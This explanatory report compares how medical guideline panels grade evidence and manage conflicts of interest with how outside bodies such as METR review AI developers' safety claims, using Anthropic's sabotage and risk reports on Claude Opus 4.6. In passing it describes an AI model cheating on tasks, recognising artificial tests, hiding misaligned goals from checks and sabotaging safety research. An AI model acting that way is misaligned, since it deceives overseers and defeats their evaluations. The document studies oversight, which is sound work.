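# Grading evidence and managing conflicts of interest in bodies that endorse AI safety claims

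## Who endorses AI safety claims, and what medical guideline panels do

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish claims about how safe those systems are, and outside organisations increasingly judge those claims. An endorsing body is an outside organisation that publishes such a judgement. The practice is recent. In an October 2024 talk, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that under the standard arrangement "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). By the autumn of 2026, several companies had pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

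Medicine has had a similar problem for much longer. A clinical guideline advises clinicians on how to treat or prevent a condition, and a guideline panel reviews the evidence and issues the advice. Panels mostly judge studies that other people ran, and the maker of the drug or device often designed and paid for those studies. Over several decades, medical organisations have developed rules for grading such evidence and for handling panel members who stand to gain from the panel's advice. Researchers have documented cases in which these rules failed.

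### One claim, from the developer's tests to an outside judgement

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety claim about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* puts the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as distorting the results of safety research. The claim does not cover catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse the model.

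No single test measures that risk, so Anthropic argued for it through four supporting claims:

- The company's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently across ordinary use.
- Anthropic's checks found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those checks.
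- The model's limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's security and monitoring.

These claims are based on tests in which staff ran the model through simulated scenarios, examined its internal workings and monitored its use in pilot deployments. Staff also gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the code of each training environment (a task that rewards the model for good results) and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, though the scoring failed to run on a small minority.

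The outside judgement came in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received the report on 11 February, including five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version. It asked the company more than two dozen questions and learned some things that ordinary readers could not have known. For example, the scoring of training environments had failed for 4% of them, and Anthropic had done a basic human review of those. METR sent a draft of its review to Anthropic on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from an updated review. METR published both versions of its review in March and advised readers to use the earlier one, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

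METR rated each claim on three points: whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It rated the headline claim "sufficient" for information, "significant issue(s)" for reasoning, and "agree". It entered "uncertain" for the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals. Its reviewers suspected that the model could often recognise artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. They also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR had itself found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although the detection procedures differed. Its second major objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities.

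METR therefore accepted the conclusion but found several steps of the argument weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was not available at release. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic leaves out most of this. Anthropic also had the right to block publication of the review but did not use it.

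Later reports are longer and more intricate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment question into eight claims, some with several sub-claims, and attaches verbal odds such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to many of them. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. METR reviewed this claim too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's two reviews therefore involved quite different amounts of checking.

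### First-, second- and third-party assessment

Auditors in many industries classify an assessment by the examiner's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a direct interest in the product, typically as a customer inspecting a supplier. In AI, "second-party" often also covers contractors the developer hires to test a model. A third-party assessor is independent of both the maker and the buyer.

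Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came with an internal review by Anthropic staff (first-party) and an independent review by METR (third-party). The boundary between second and third party is less clear in practice. METR takes no funding from AI companies, which suggests third-party status, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them, and in the Opus 4.6 case it worked under a nondisclosure agreement.

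Developers use the term broadly. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of leading AI companies, lists three functions for outside assessors. The first is confirmation, in which assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests or ask whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz on pathogens might reveal an ability to make biological weapons, or only a good knowledge of microbiology. They may also check the whole argument from test results to conclusion, which is mostly what METR did for Opus 4.6. The second function is robustness, in which assessors test the model with methods they choose. The third is supplementation, in which they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal testing. This looks more like second-party work, and a firm that provides it has not necessarily endorsed anything.

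### The kinds of endorsing body

Six kinds of organisation now endorse judgements about AI safety. They differ in what they sign and where their money comes from.

| Kind of body | Example | What it puts its name to | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Results of its own tests, or a judgement on a developer's risk argument | Donors and foundations; in some cases developers |
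| Commercial auditor | Accenture | A finding on whether a company meets agreed criteria or follows its stated procedures | The company under audit |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Results of its own tests, usually without a verdict on whether to release the model | Taxpayers |
| Standards committee | The European committee on AI standards | The text of a standard, which others then apply to products | Members' employers, through staff time |
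| Scientific panel | The panel behind the International AI Safety Report | A summary of the evidence across the field | Governments, and universities through staff time |
| Public scorecard | The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Grades that compare companies | Donors |

Only some of these bodies judge particular models. A standards committee describes an adequate process, and somebody else later decides whether a given company has followed it. A scientific panel may offer only general principles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, did this without arguing for or against any specific law. A developer can also cite a government institute's results in its own case, as Anthropic did when its report on Opus 4.6 cited the UK institute's testing of earlier models. Such a citation does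 not mean that the institute agrees with the developer's conclusion.

Buyers and the public have little help in telling these bodies apart. According to Stanford HAI, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, or in which areas. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results were hard to compare without technical standards.

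### How a guideline panel reaches a recommendation

The sponsor of a clinical guideline, usually a medical society, a government agency or the World Health Organization, picks a topic and appoints a panel. Most panels combine clinicians and researchers from the field with specialists in research methods, and many now include patients.

The panel turns the topic into questions that studies can answer. A good question names a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes of interest. For example, the panel might ask whether taking a blood thinner, compared with not taking one, changes the number of strokes, serious bleeds and deaths among adults with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke). "How should doctors treat atrial fibrillation?" would be too broad. The panel chooses the outcomes before seeing the results because otherwise it could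 pick the ones that make the treatment look good.

The next step is a systematic review, often done by a separate team. Before it starts, the team writes down its search terms and its rules for including studies. It then searches the medical databases and extracts the results of every study that fits. It examines each study for risk of bias, the chance that flaws in design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. If the studies are similar enough, the team combines their results into a single estimate. Reviewers then rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome, which is how confident one can be that the true effect lies close to the estimate, or on one side of a threshold. Many panels use a formal system called GRADE for this.

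Even with good evidence, the panel must weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, taking account of what patients care about and what the treatment costs. Blood thinners, for example, prevent strokes but cause bleeding. After discussion, the panel votes or reaches a consensus. A strong recommendation means that nearly all such patients should receive the treatment, while a conditional one means that the decision depends more on the individual patient. The panel then sends the draft to external reviewers, and often to professional societies and the public. It answers their comments, revises the text and publishes it, ideally with the evidence behind each recommendation.

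In the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic did most of these jobs itself. It chose the question, ran most of the tests, selected the evidence and wrote the conclusion. METR contributed some of its own measurements, but it joined at roughly the stage when a guideline goes out for external review.

### Conflicts of interest, disclosure and recusal

A conflict of interest exists when someone who has to judge a question has a stake that could sway their judgement. The term does not imply misconduct. A panel member who owns shares in a drug company may judge its drug fairly, but colleagues and readers have no reliable way to know.

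A financial conflict of interest comes from money, such as shares, consulting fees, research grants or a salary. An intellectual conflict of interest comes from a person's own research or public position. A cardiologist who led the main trial of a drug has a reputation at stake when a panel discusses that drug, even if the manufacturer paid them nothing. Intellectual conflicts are harder to manage because experts tend to have them, and a panel without anyone who had worked on the question might not understand the trials well. Sponsors can also have conflicts, as when a medical society takes money from companies whose products its guidelines cover.

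Panels have two basic tools for managing conflicts of interest, disclosure and recusal. Disclosure means that members declare their interests, normally before appointment and again in the published guideline. Readers learn of the interest, but the member still has it. Recusal means that a conflicted member withdraws from a discussion or a vote. Some panels bar the member only from voting, so the member can still argue for a position beforehand. Stricter sponsors bar people with relevant financial interests from chairing the panel, or from serving on it at all.

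AI evaluation has begun to borrow these ideas, starting with financial ties. Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Personal ties have received less attention. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. The argument describes the conflict persuasively, but recusal works only if somebody equally qualified can step in, and the Frontier Model Forum's account of the field suggests that there are few candidates.

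### Why the comparison fits, and where it first breaks down

Guideline panels and AI evaluators are both made up of experts whose opinions carry weight because outsiders cannot easily assess the evidence themselves. In both fields, that evidence often comes from the seller, who decides which studies to run, knows the results first and profits from a favourable reading. Grading rules and conflict-of-interest rules exist to make the experts' judgement reliable under those conditions.

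Medical evidence, however, differs from the evidence for AI safety claims because it usually comes from measuring outcomes in many patients. Suppose that 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular severe reaction. If the true rate of the reaction were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A panel therefore has decent grounds for saying that the reaction is rarer than that.

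Claims about AI catastrophes concern events that have not happened, and no comparable sum is available for them. The same model produces millions of conversations, so they are not independent in the way that patients are, and few of them offer any opportunity for catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could in principle avoid noticeable bad acts for many months after release, though the company thinks this is very unlikely without earlier warning signs. The weeks of quiet deployment that reassured METR are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of weeks in a drug trial.

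Bommasani and colleagues write that medicine can favour particular methods, such as randomised trials, because its scientific foundations are stronger, whereas AI policy has to admit a wider range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, is more doubtful about what outsiders can endorse. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. On this view, outside groups should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing concrete evidence, which they should publish as fully as they can so that other scientists can form their own opinion of the risk and of the evaluators.

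## GRADE, the system guideline panels use to rate evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely accepted method in medicine for stating how far clinicians can trust a body of evidence. An international group of researchers developed it. More than 80 organisations had adopted it by 2015, according to Alexander's *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), a doctoral thesis on its use at the World Health Organization (WHO).

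A panel that uses GRADE first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and then issues a strong or conditional recommendation. Because these judgements are separate, a panel can conclude that a drug certainly works but that many patients could reasonably refuse it.

The guidance on how to do this grew into a large and scattered literature. In 2025 GRADE's developers published a shorter version, Core GRADE, as a series of seven articles in the *BMJ*. Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that users needed a concise and well-organised account of the essentials.

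### The question, the outcomes and the starting level

A panel using GRADE begins with a question that specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and outcomes. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt et al., 2025) advises panels to consider at this stage whether effects may differ between groups of patients. A treatment that cuts everyone's risk of death by the same proportion prevents more deaths among high-risk patients than among the same number of low-risk patients, so the panel may need to answer the question separately for each group.

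Next, the panel ranks the outcomes by their importance to patients. For blood thinners in atrial fibrillation, strokes, serious bleeds and deaths would be critical, while minor bruising would probably be left out. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, writing for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, limit the summary table to seven outcomes. Reviewers rate each outcome separately because the same trials can provide good evidence on survival but poor evidence on quality of life, which is harder to track for years. The overall rating is that of the critical outcome with the weakest evidence, so excellent data on strokes cannot make up for poor data on bleeding.

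The definitions in this table follow GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook*, and the wording in the last column follows *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Certainty | Meaning | How reviewers word the result |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect very probably lies close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
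| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

Core GRADE has reviewers rate certainty relative to a threshold. They can choose the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important, and state how sure they are that the true effect exceeds it. Or they can choose zero and state how sure they are that the treatment has any effect. Choosing zero requires fewer value judgements but gives patients less information.

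Reviewers start randomised trials at high certainty, because random allocation leaves only chance differences between the groups. They start observational studies at low certainty. In these studies, patients and doctors choose the treatment, so people who receive it usually differ from those who do not, and statistical adjustment rarely removes every difference.

Harms that only the treatment can cause are an exception. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went into hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events are so rare in any given month without the procedure that a comparison group would have added little. Reviewers can therefore treat the figures as high-certainty evidence.

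### Five reasons to lower the rating

The first check is for risk of bias. Staff who know which treatment the next patient will get may steer sicker people away from it. Doctors who know who is on the drug may treat those patients differently, and patients who drop out may be doing worse than those who stay. Reviewers check each trial for such flaws, classify it as at low or high risk of bias, and work out how much of the pooled estimate comes from the high-risk trials. Guyatt and colleagues suggest lowering the evidence rating when those trials carry more than about 65% of the statistical weight, or possibly from 55%.

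If the trials at low risk of bias carry enough weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the trials at high risk. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that treated patients left hospital 1.0 day sooner, while the high-risk trials found that they left 4.4 days sooner. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers could have used all the trials without lowering the rating, because a flawed trial can still produce an accurate result.

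The direction of a bias matters too. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking it, which would, if anything, have led them to blame it for too many symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the flaw strengthened the case that the drug was safe.

Much of this depends on how many checklist items a trial must fail before reviewers class it as high-risk. One team set the threshold at one, another at two, and a third at three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable. They also concede that nobody knows how often such flaws distort results.

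Inconsistency means that studies disagree by more than chance would explain. Reviewers compare the estimates, check whether the confidence intervals overlap and calculate statistics such as I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not account for. BMJ Best Practice explains these checks. Sometimes the disagreement has a real cause, such as a drug that helps only people with severe disease, but reviewers who test enough subgroups are likely to find such a pattern by chance. Under the criteria in *Core GRADE 3* (2025), a subgroup finding is more credible if the reviewers predicted it, including its direction, as one of a few hypotheses. Its credibility also depends on whether the comparison is within or between trials. If the finding is credible, the reviewers rate each subgroup separately.

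Indirectness is a mismatch between what researchers studied and the question the panel has to answer. For example, the trial patients may be younger than the patients the guideline covers, or the trials may have measured bone density when the panel cares about fractures. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes a WHO panel on avian influenza that had small case series, laboratory work and good trials on seasonal influenza. The panel rated the evidence for the antiviral drug oseltamivir as very low. Simulated tests of AI models also have the problem of indirectness.

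Imprecision is uncertainty from few observations or wide intervals. Reviewers lower the rating if the 95% confidence interval crosses their chosen threshold. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with another result on steroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The rating falls if the panel considers 10 fewer deaths the smallest important difference, because the interval crosses that threshold, but it stands if the panel considers 5 enough.

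When an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, panels usually lower the rating by two levels, which alone takes randomised evidence from high to low. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more.

Small trials can also produce impressive effects that later trials fail to repeat. When an effect looks implausibly large, reviewers therefore check the total number of patients even if the interval crosses no threshold. They compare it with the optimal information size, the number that a single well-planned trial would need. With a baseline risk of 10%, a target reduction of 25%, a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, the usual formula gives about 2,000 patients per group:

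n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925] ÷ (0.10 − 0.075)² ≈ 2,000

If the trials together fall short of that total, reviewers lower the rating by one level, or by two if they fall far short.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 remained unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. For another antidepressant, reboxetine, the published data overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

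Reviewers seldom have the missing studies, so they look for signs of them. They plot each study's result against its precision. The points should form a symmetrical funnel, and a gap where small negative studies should be suggests that some are missing. Researchers dispute whether a maker's funding should count as a source of bias in its own right, but under Core GRADE it is a reason to suspect publication bias if all the studies are small and industry ran most of them. One example is a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, which found large benefits in 11 industry-sponsored trials of 40 to 234 patients each.

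### Three reasons to raise it

Reviewers can raise observational evidence from low to moderate or high, usually because the effect is so large that hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. They consider adding one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death as those who slept on their backs, which was enough to raise the evidence one level.

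A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer became more common as people drank more coffee. The cause turned out to be smoking, since heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

The third reason applies when any remaining bias would have worked against the observed result. If a treatment went mainly to the sickest patients and they still did better than the others, the effect is probably real and may be larger than it looks. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* still includes this reason, but Core GRADE dropped it and kept the other two.

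### A worked example

Take an invented case, in which a panel asks whether a new heart drug prevents deaths within a year. Among similar patients who do not take the drug, 100 in every 1,000 die. Several randomised trials together give a relative risk of 0.80, meaning that patients on the drug died 0.80 times as often as the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.07. To express this as numbers of people, the reviewers multiply the baseline risk by one minus the relative risk:

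- Best estimate: 100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20 fewer deaths per 1,000.
- Favourable end of the interval: 100 × (1 − 0.60) = 40 fewer.
- Unfavourable end: 100 × (1 − 1.07) = −7, which means 7 more.

The panel decides that 10 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest difference that matters. The best estimate is a larger reduction than that, so the reviewers rate their certainty that the drug reduces deaths by an important amount. They lower the rating because the interval also includes smaller reductions and a slight increase, but only by one level because it stops short of 10 extra deaths per 1,000.

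The trials that contribute 70% of the weight also lost touch with many patients, more of them in the drug group. If some of the missing patients died, the drug looks better than it is. The remaining trials are too small to rely on alone, so the reviewers lower the rating by another level.

| Step | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All the trials are randomised | High |
| Imprecision | The interval crosses 10 fewer deaths but not 10 more | Moderate |
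| Risk of bias | Trials with many missing patients carry 70% of the weight | Low |
| Inconsistency, indirectness, publication bias | No serious concern | Low |

The reviewers would report that the drug may bring an important reduction in deaths. Without the flaw, "may" would have been "likely".

A different threshold or baseline risk would change the rating. If the panel had set the smallest important difference at 5 deaths, the interval would have included an important harm, and the panel would have rated the evidence down two levels for imprecision, to very low. For patients with a baseline risk of 20 per 1,000, the same relative risk gives 4 fewer deaths, with an interval from 8 fewer to 1.4 more. Every value in that range is below the panel's original threshold of 10, so the reviewers would rate their certainty that the drug makes little or no difference, and they would not rate down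 for imprecision. The flaw would also matter less, because a bias in the drug's favour implies that any real benefit is even smaller.

Some cases have no single right answer. A reader of Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page asked how to rate a similar result, a relative risk of 0.88 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13, when the threshold is zero. The reply favoured taking off two levels because a 13% increase in deaths was a substantial possibility, but said one level might be fairer if the evidence had already lost a level for another reason and "very low" seemed too harsh.

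### From certainty to a recommendation

Before recommending what patients should do, a panel must weigh benefits, harms, values and costs as well as the certainty of the evidence. In Andrews and colleagues' scheme, a strong recommendation becomes less likely when benefits and harms are more closely balanced, the evidence is weaker, patients' preferences vary more or the cost is higher.

Patients' values can change a panel's recommendation even when everyone accepts the same estimates of benefit and harm. One panel on blood thinners stated that a typical patient would regard preventing one stroke as worth three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. When researchers asked patients, most said they would accept a 22% risk of a serious bleed to cut their risk of a stroke by 8 percentage points, but a few would accept only a small risk of bleeding. Panels often lack such studies and must rely on their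 members' experience with patients.

An evidence-to-decision framework is a form on which the panel records these judgements. Andrews and colleagues give an early version with four rows: the balance of good and bad outcomes, confidence in the evidence, patients' values, and resources. The panel enters a judgement and the reason for it in each row. In their example, on exercise and education programmes for people recovering from a flare-up of chronic lung disease, all four judgements favour a strong recommendation. Fewer patients return to hospital, the burden is small, patients agree on what matters, and the savings offset the cost.

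Later forms give panels fixed answers to choose from. When JSICM, the Japanese society for intensive care medicine, compared dopamine with adrenaline, its form let the panel rate the desirable effects as trivial, small, moderate or large, or answer "varies" or "don't know". Core GRADE separates primary from secondary considerations, according to a summary by HIFA (2025), a global health information network. Panels always consider benefits, harms, certainty and values, and they add costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness when advising on a whole population. The form does not add up the answers, and the panel still has to decide how much each row matters. But a reader who disagrees with the recommendation can find the row they dispute.

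### When weak evidence can support a strong recommendation

The history of hormone therapy shows why GRADE's developers are wary of strong advice based on weak evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that taking hormones after the menopause substantially lowered the risk of heart disease. Equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Doctors read panels' recommendations as strong, and many urged their patients to take hormones. Randomised trials later refuted the benefit for the heart, at least in women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. Andrews and colleagues argue that the evidence justified only a weak recommendation, perhaps against the treatment.

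The invented heart drug would therefore normally receive a conditional recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 7* that strong recommendations "in general" require high or moderate certainty. Andrews and colleagues list five situations that can justify an exception. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The examples come from their paper and from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a guide for users of guideline software.

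| State of the evidence | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit in a life-threatening situation | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or high cost | Against the treatment | Whole-body scans to screen for cancer |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, good evidence that one is less harmful | For the less harmful option | Drugs to clear a stomach infection, rather than radiotherapy or surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma |
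| Good evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one is more harmful | Against the option that may be more harmful | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy |
| Weak evidence of a possible catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

Four of the five favour caution, steering patients away from a treatment or towards the safer of two. A panel can strongly recommend an unproven treatment only when a patient's life is at risk.

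### How panels use GRADE in practice

*World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander, Bero and colleagues, 2014) examines whether panels followed this advice in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of 116 guidelines, 43 used GRADE to rate both certainty and strength. These contained 289 strong recommendations, of which 160, or 55%, rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. A quick update in 2013 found a higher share in newly released guidelines, 52 out of 64. About nine in ten of the strong recommendations on weak evidence in the original sample favoured an intervention, whereas the exceptions GRADE permits mostly favour caution.

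That headline figure does not distinguish a reckless recommendation from a poorly labelled one. For a follow-up study, which forms part of Alexander's thesis, reviewers went through the 160 recommendations and sorted them:

- 25 fitted one of the five situations.
- 33 rested on better evidence than the panel had given itself credit for. A panel had rated the evidence for testing couples together for HIV as low, for example, although a randomised trial had found that it reduced unprotected sex.
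- 29 were statements of good practice that panels should not have rated at all, such as promptly separating people with symptoms of tuberculosis from other patients.
- 73 should have been conditional.

Just under half of the 160 recommendations were therefore too strong for their evidence. In another 62, the advice may have been sound but the panel had misused GRADE, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the label. The reviewers also could not easily tell what the panel had compared the treatment with in 89 of the 160, although naming the comparison is part of GRADE's first step.

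The sorting required judgement. Agreement between reviewers on whether a recommendation followed GRADE's guidance was 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of GRADE's leading developers, Gordon Guyatt and Holger Schünemann, were among the authors, and Guyatt supervised the thesis. They knew the rules very well, but they also had an intellectual stake in finding the panels at fault rather than the system.

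Alexander then interviewed panel members about their reasons. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were useful. Others cited politics, funding and long-standing practice, or felt sure of a benefit even though they had formally rated the evidence for it as low. The methods specialists who had worked with the panels described resistance to GRADE's rules and suspected that financial and other conflicts of interest played a part. The panel members' doubts have some basis, since a health ministry may be slower to pay for a programme that WHO only conditionally recommends. But a strong recommendation implies that the ministry need not examine the question further, even when local conditions differ.

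Like WHO, other guideline bodies often make strong recommendations on low certainty evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023), a study of one set of national guidelines, counted 151 strong recommendations, of which 96 (64%) were based on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. The share ranged from 6% to 100% between guidelines, and three of the five guidelines at 100% dealt with emergencies, where one of the exceptions may apply.

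*Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* (2024) found 91 of 104 such recommendations acceptable in guidelines that used GRADE, whereas the reviewers of WHO guidelines accepted 25 of 160. The difference may reflect better panels, more lenient reviewers or both. In guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine, the 2024 paper found only 19 of 504 acceptable.

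### Agreement, prediction and the developers' replies

GRADE is widely used, but few studies have tested its reliability. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, noted that researchers had written a great deal about the system but had seldom evaluated it systematically. Reem Mustafa and colleagues concluded in 2013 that two trained raters could apply it reproducibly, and that raters agreed with each other more when using GRADE than when relying on intuition. That is encouraging for the final rating, but the judgments that feed into it can be less reliable. Guyatt and colleagues themselves cite studies in which raters agreed poorly when using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging risk of bias. Other researchers have tried to make ratings more consistent, for instance with *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (2014).

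Two raters can agree and both be wrong, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. A tougher test is whether ratings predict how estimates change as new trials are published. Estimates rated high should hardly change, while those rated low should change often. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues ran such a test and found that the ratings poorly predicted which estimates would stay stable. This weakens the case for reading "high" or "low" as a measured probability, but it matters less for a panel that mainly wants to know which flaws the evidence has.

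In the WHO follow-up, GRADE's developers and their co-authors wrote that subjective decisions are inevitable and that the aim is to make them transparent. They suggested that WHO's panels may need more training in GRADE's methods, and they called for research into what motivates such recommendations. Core GRADE drops some of the finer distinctions. For example, earlier guidance let reviewers separate small, moderate and large effects, but Guyatt and colleagues left this out of the core method because users had found it difficult and it added little.

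Clarity Research's advice on hard cases is more open to objection. A rating, in its view, should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their overall impression as informed judges. If the rules seem to produce too high a rating, the raters should conclude that they have misapplied the rules and look again for reasons to lower it. This protects against mechanical scoring. The advice was prompted by a case in which a single small trial with only a handful of deaths appeared to deserve a high rating, which was plainly wrong. But the advice also lets a panel with a settled opinion choose the rating it wants and then find reasons for it.

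One reader similarly complained, in a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed*, that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The written reasons offer some protection against this. A panel that lowers a rating by one level for imprecision because the confidence interval includes an important harm has to say so, and a critic can challenge that step without redoing the whole review. This works only if the panel publishes its thresholds and reasons with the rating and someone outside the panel reads them.

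## Anthropic's staff survey on automated research and METR's review of it

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader Risk Report on all its models. Part of the Risk Report concerns automated research and development (R&D), in which AI does the work of human scientists and engineers. Anthropic fears that this could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or give a model with harmful aims access to powerful new technology. If AI automated research on AI itself, many other dangers could arrive sooner. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 as very low, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. In a review published in May, METR accepted the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

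### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic had automated tests for this kind of ability, each with a threshold. If a model scored below the thresholds, the company could rule out the ability with some confidence. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of these thresholds. It scored 0.613 on a set of small research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had set for ruling out the skills of an entry-level researcher. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well beyond the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of an expert's work. On difficult software problems, it solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, just short of the threshold of 22.5.

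In the system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic described its case for ruling out the ability as "more tenuous than for any previous model". The company therefore relied mainly on people who used the model at work. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. It told them to assume improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks.

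Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that people without much experience of a model are poorly placed to judge it. Anthropic set no pass mark beforehand, but it expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive many yes answers across most of the company.

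The first answers were mixed:

- 11 of the 16 thought a replacement unlikely within three months.
- 3 thought it likely.
- 2 thought it already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not chosen "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or grew more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report states that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

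That was not quite accurate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". So after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

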